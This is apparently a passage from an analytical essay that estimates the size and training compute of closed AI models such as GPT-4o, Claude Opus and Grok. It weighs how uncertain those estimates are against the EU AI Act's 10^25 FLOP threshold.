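| Speed compared with GPT-4 Turbo | 240 to 550 billion |
| Recall of obscure facts (Li) | about 390 billion in total (120 billion to 1.2 trillion) |
| Recall of famous texts (Nikolić) | at least 111 billion in total; 139 billion if dense |
| Benchmark scores (Epoch AI) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The estimates from speed and price and from obscure facts have largely unrelated errors, since one depends on how OpenAI runs the model and the other on what the model has stored. An analyst can therefore average them, giving more weight to the more precise one:

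ln S = (w₁ × ln S₁ + w₂ × ln S₂) ÷ (w₁ + w₂), where w = 1 ÷ (ln F)²

S is the size and F is the factor of its 90% interval. The factor for the combined estimate is e^(1/√(w₁ + w₂)). Ege Erdil warned that his estimate from speed and price could easily be off by a factor of 2, so a factor of 3 is safer for a 90% interval. Combining 200 billion parameters (within a factor of 3) and 390 billion (within a factor of 3.2) gives about 270 billion within a factor of 2.2, or 120 to 610 billion. Patel's estimate of 600 billion is just inside that range.

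The test on famous texts gives a similar range if GPT-4o is a mixture of experts. Nikolić's formula, which he fitted to dense models, puts GPT-4o at 139 billion parameters. It underestimated 15 of the 16 open mixtures of experts he tested, by factors of about 1.5 to 5. Errors of the same size would mean GPT-4o has roughly 210 to 700 billion parameters. The formula was always within a factor of 2 for dense models, so a dense GPT-4o would have at most about 280 billion.

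The estimates agree less well on the size of GPT-4o relative to GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 68.6% on Li's questions and GPT-4o scored 65.4%, which by his formula makes GPT-4 only 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o, whereas Erdil estimated that it was eight times as large. Li's formula also puts GPT-4 at about 620 billion parameters, a third of the leaked 1.8 trillion, although the interval around his estimate extends to 2.0 trillion. The 3.2-point gap between the scores is too small to settle the ratio, but it is a reason to doubt that GPT-4o had much below 200 billion parameters.

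These estimates of total size agree fairly well. It is harder to reconcile them with the compute estimate. Dividing 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by six times the active parameter count gives the number of training tokens that each combination of size and design would need:

| Total parameters | 5.5% active, like DeepSeek-V3 | About 16% active, like the leaked GPT-4 | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 576 trillion | 181 trillion | 32 trillion |
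| 390 billion | 295 trillion | 104 trillion | 16 trillion |
| 600 billion | 192 trillion | 68 trillion | 11 trillion |

Well-resourced open developers have trained models on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, and any estimate above about 160 trillion would need specific evidence. By that standard, all the designs as sparse as DeepSeek-V3 are implausible. So is the combination of Epoch's best-known figures for GPT-4o's parameter count and training compute, unless the model is denser than GPT-4. A version of GPT-4 shrunk to 200 billion parameters would have about 35 billion active parameters and would need about 180 trillion tokens to reach Epoch's compute figure.

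Two combinations of model size and training data are credible. The first is a dense model with 200 billion parameters trained on 32 trillion tokens. It fits all the evidence except Patel's remark, but it would be an odd choice for OpenAI, since leaked details describe GPT-4 as a mixture of experts and the later gpt-oss models are too. The second is a model with Patel's 600 billion parameters, about 93 billion of them active, trained on 68 trillion tokens. That would be a lot of data for 2024, when Meta used about 15 trillion tokens, but compute estimates from benchmark imputation are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the true compute was that much lower, the model would have needed only 31 trillion tokens.

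These two readings give between about 90 and 200 billion active parameters. The lower end is close to the 100 billion that Epoch assumed for GPT-5, which may share GPT-4o's base model. With 100 billion active parameters, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to 63 trillion training tokens.

The model could still be small and sparse if the imputed compute is far too high. The range that Epoch used elsewhere for GPT-4o starts at 10²⁵ FLOP. With that much compute, a model with 35 billion active parameters would have needed 48 trillion training tokens.

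### Claude Opus and Grok 4.20

Estimates for Claude Opus concern several versions, which may differ in size:

| Evidence | Version | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk's statement | not given | 5 trillion |
| Memory of Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra | Opus 4 | at most about 3 trillion |
| Speed compared with open models | Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 1.3 to 4 trillion |
| Recall of obscure facts (Li) | Opus 4.6, with thinking | 1.6 trillion (0.5 to 5.1 trillion) |
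| Recall of famous texts (Nikolić) | Opus 4.6 | at least 433 billion |

Nikolić's formula for dense models puts Opus 4.6 at 866 billion parameters. If it underestimates Opus by a factor of 1.5 to 5, as it does most open mixtures of experts, the true total would be 1.3 to 4.4 trillion, almost the same range as the estimate from speed. The match deserves some caution because the largest dense model behind the formula has 405 billion parameters, so the figure for Opus is an extrapolation. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of comments on AI hardware and model size, also puts Opus 4.5 at "probably" multiple trillions. Nesov ties that figure to the memory needed to serve such a model, so it is not independent of the argument from Amazon's chips.

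A reasonable range for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 is therefore 1.3 to 4 trillion total parameters, and Musk's figure of 5 trillion is a little above it. Training compute is much less certain. The best models for comparing estimates are Opus 4 and 4.1, which almost certainly share a base model. Anthropic described 4.1 as a post-training update, and the two versions gave the same wrong answer to eight of the nine hard questions that both got wrong in Li's test. Li's estimate for Opus 4.1 and Epoch's for Opus 4 should therefore describe nearly the same weights.

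Li's size estimate and Epoch's compute estimate for Opus 4.1 don't fit together well. Li's formula gives the model about 850 billion parameters with thinking switched on. If 16% of them were active, about 130 billion, training would have taken about 190 trillion tokens to reach Epoch's central estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 64 trillion to reach the bottom of Epoch's range, 5 × 10²⁵. If the model were instead at the top of Li's interval, 2.7 trillion parameters, with the same share active, the central compute estimate would imply about 60 trillion tokens. Either the compute estimate is too high or the size estimate is too low, and the second is quite likely because Opus often refuses questions.

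The evidence about total size is better for Grok 4.20, since Musk's figure of 0.5 trillion parameters for his own company's model is close to Li's estimate of about 0.7 trillion. But xAI has published neither the share of parameters that are active nor the number of training tokens. If the model has 0.5 trillion parameters, with 5.5% to 16% of them active, and was trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, pre-training would have taken between 2.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute is therefore uncertain by a factor of almost eight even with a reliable figure for total size, before counting reinforcement learning.

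### Estimates checked against later disclosures

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than a check against the truth, and such checks are rare. xAI's Grok 2 offers a partial one. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk, and labelled the figure High-precision. xAI later released the weights, and the model has 115 billion active parameters. The implied number of training tokens is

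D = 3.0 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 115 billion) ≈ 43 trillion

This token count is slightly higher than the largest that open developers have published, and almost three times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 in the same year. If xAI used Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens, the true compute was about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch's figure was 2.8 times too high. The weights aren't enough to determine the true compute, but they do show that Epoch's estimate is possible, which is not the case for some combinations of figures for GPT-4o.

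Estimates of size and dimensions have passed clearer tests. For example, OpenAI confirmed the hidden dimensions measured through its API, and Musk gave figures for the Grok models. None of these tests involved an estimate of training compute.

Nikolić also tested the pairwise comparison that produced the bound of 111 billion parameters for GPT-4o. He ran it on all 342 ordered pairs of his 19 dense models, and when it indicated that one model was larger, it was correct about 91% of the time. The bound is safer for a mixture of experts, because such a model usually retains less information than a dense model with the same total number of parameters.

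How much an author revises an estimate also indicates how reliable it is. Li's first version estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion parameters, and his revised version estimates it at 1.6 trillion. The two figures differ by a factor of 3.3, slightly more than the factor of 3.2 he now gives as the 90% interval.

Revisions to Epoch's figures are harder to follow because its changelog records new definitions and a new column order, but no changes to individual estimates. For example, someone who looks up GPT-4.5 on the 10²⁵ list would not know that Epoch's later hardware figures suggest a much larger training run.

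### The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

A developer knows, at least roughly, whether its model took more than the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Everyone else must rely on estimates, many of which are close to that threshold. Epoch's list has a compute figure for 25 of its 33 models. Fourteen of these figures are 3 × 10²⁵ or lower, so an error of a factor of 3 could put those models at or under the threshold. Only Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 have figures above 10²⁶, which would still exceed the threshold if they were too high by a factor of 10.

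If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the width of the 90% interval gives the chance that a model is really above 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Estimate, in FLOP | Known within 3× | Known within 10× | Known within 31× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 99% | 87% | 78% |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | nearly 100% | 97% | 90% |

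Epoch estimates that Mistral Large and two other models each used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Whatever the grade of such an estimate, the chance that the true figure is above 10²⁵ is only slightly better than even. GPT-4, estimated at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, has a 64% chance of being above 10²⁵ if the estimate's Speculative grade is taken literally. That chance is probably too low, since the leaked details of GPT-4's hardware and design all imply about 2 × 10²⁵, but it allows for the leak being wrong.

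The first row explains why Epoch also names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. Some have intervals that include the threshold. For others, Epoch had too little information to make an estimate but suspected a large training run because of the model's leaderboard position and the developer's resources.

A few models are on the main list because of an assumption rather than a calculation. Inflection-2.5 would be at only 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Epoch took 40% of its figure for GPT-4, but Epoch assumes that the model used at least as much compute as Inflection-2. Epoch has no compute figure for OpenAI's video model Sora, but included it because it produces better video than Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and because OpenAI had more computing resources.

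Epoch's list also depends on how it searched for candidates. It reviewed releases by seven large developers and looked for models that scored at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest model known to exceed the threshold. The benchmark search could miss a model trained inefficiently with a lot of compute, and it would pick up an efficient model trained with less.

GPT-4o shows how much can depend on one unknown. Epoch lists it at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the line. With 15 to 40 trillion training tokens, the possible designs give:

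| Design of GPT-4o | Active parameters | Training compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 200 billion, as sparse as the leaked GPT-4 | 35 billion | 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 8.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 600 billion, as sparse as the leaked GPT-4 | 93 billion | 8.4 × 10²⁴ to 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 200 billion, dense | 200 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 4.8 × 10²⁵ |

The first design would be below the threshold and the last above it, although both have the same total size. The case that GPT-4o is above the threshold therefore depends mainly on its benchmark scores.

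### Single decisions and trends over many models

Estimates too rough for a legal decision about one model can still be good enough to count models or measure growth. If all 25 compute figures on Epoch's list were known within 3×, with independent errors, the expected number of those models above 10²⁵ FLOP would be about 21. If they were known only within 10×, it would be about 18. Some of the 22 doubtful models would also be above the threshold, partly offsetting the loss, so the count is fairly stable even though nobody can say which models belong in it.

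Averages are also more precise than individual estimates when the errors are independent. If n estimates are each accurate to within a factor of F with 90% confidence, their geometric mean is accurate to within a factor of F^(1/√n) with the same confidence. For 25 estimates, each accurate to within a factor of 10, that is a factor of 1.6.

Errors that many estimates share don't cancel out. Epoch appears to have estimated the training compute of seven models on its list from benchmark scores: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. If all seven estimates were 4.6 times too high, as Epoch's test estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was, six of these models would be below 10²⁵ FLOP.

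An error in one estimate can also carry over to others based on it. Epoch reasoned that Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that Opus 4 is larger still. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is based largely on imputation and a vague remark about cost. If it is too high, the estimates for the other two models are probably too high as well.

Errors in the estimates distort a growth rate less when it covers a longer period. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of notable models has grown by 4.4 times a year since 2010. If all recent figures were twice the true values and the oldest ones were correct, the true rate over 15 years would still be 4.2 times a year. Over only two years, the same error would make a true rate of 3.1 times a year look like 4.4. If every figure were too high by the same factor, the growth rate wouldn't change.

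Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that 70 notable base models came out in 2023, but that Epoch had a compute figure for only 44 of them. It attributes part of the gap to frontier developers publishing fewer details. Models missing for this reason are likely to be among the largest, so a trend based on the rest may understate growth in training compute.

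### Closed models since mid-2025

The gap has grown since then. The newest closed models on the 10²⁵ list date from the first half of 2025, and several have no compute figure. Epoch says it includes GPT-4.1 because the model outperforms GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. The run was therefore probably large, but this evidence doesn't show how large. Epoch gives no figure for o1 and o3 because benchmark imputation doesn't work for reasoning models, so the method can't be used for most leading models released since. Epoch did publish an estimate for GPT-5 later in 2025, but had to base it on guesses.

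In 2026 Epoch AI has mostly studied the industry's resources. Its research page, *AI scaling*, listed nine pieces from April to November, on subjects such as chip sales, data centres, developers' spending and response delays. None of them estimates a particular model's training compute, though Epoch's database, updated on 24 November, may contain such estimates.

Even the total compute of each company is uncertain. In Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Josh You writes that he has no great estimate for each of the five best-resourced frontier developers. OpenAI had disclosed its data centres' power capacity, which can be converted into a number of chips, but that doesn't show how the company divided them between training, research and customers.

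Spending indicates the likely scale of training. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a tenth of that went to one training run, at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, the run would use about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The one-tenth share is only an illustration, but even a share 70 times smaller would put the run at about the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. There is therefore little doubt that the largest models of 2026 exceed the threshold. Smaller, cheaper models are more likely to be hard to classify, and outsiders know even less about them.

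Size estimates exist for many 2026 models, but they don't give useful compute figures. Li puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about 3.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. Across that interval, if 3.2% to 16% of the weights are active and the model was trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, training could have taken from 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Li gives no estimates for the Gemini 3 models because he used Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort his questions by difficulty, which inflates that model's score.

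The lack of published figures also makes forecasts hard to check. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Checking which was closest would require estimating the training compute of dozens of closed models to within a factor of a few. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, projects that a 2031 model will use 11 times the pre-training compute of a 2028 one. That projection will be just as hard to test if developers still don't publish their training compute.
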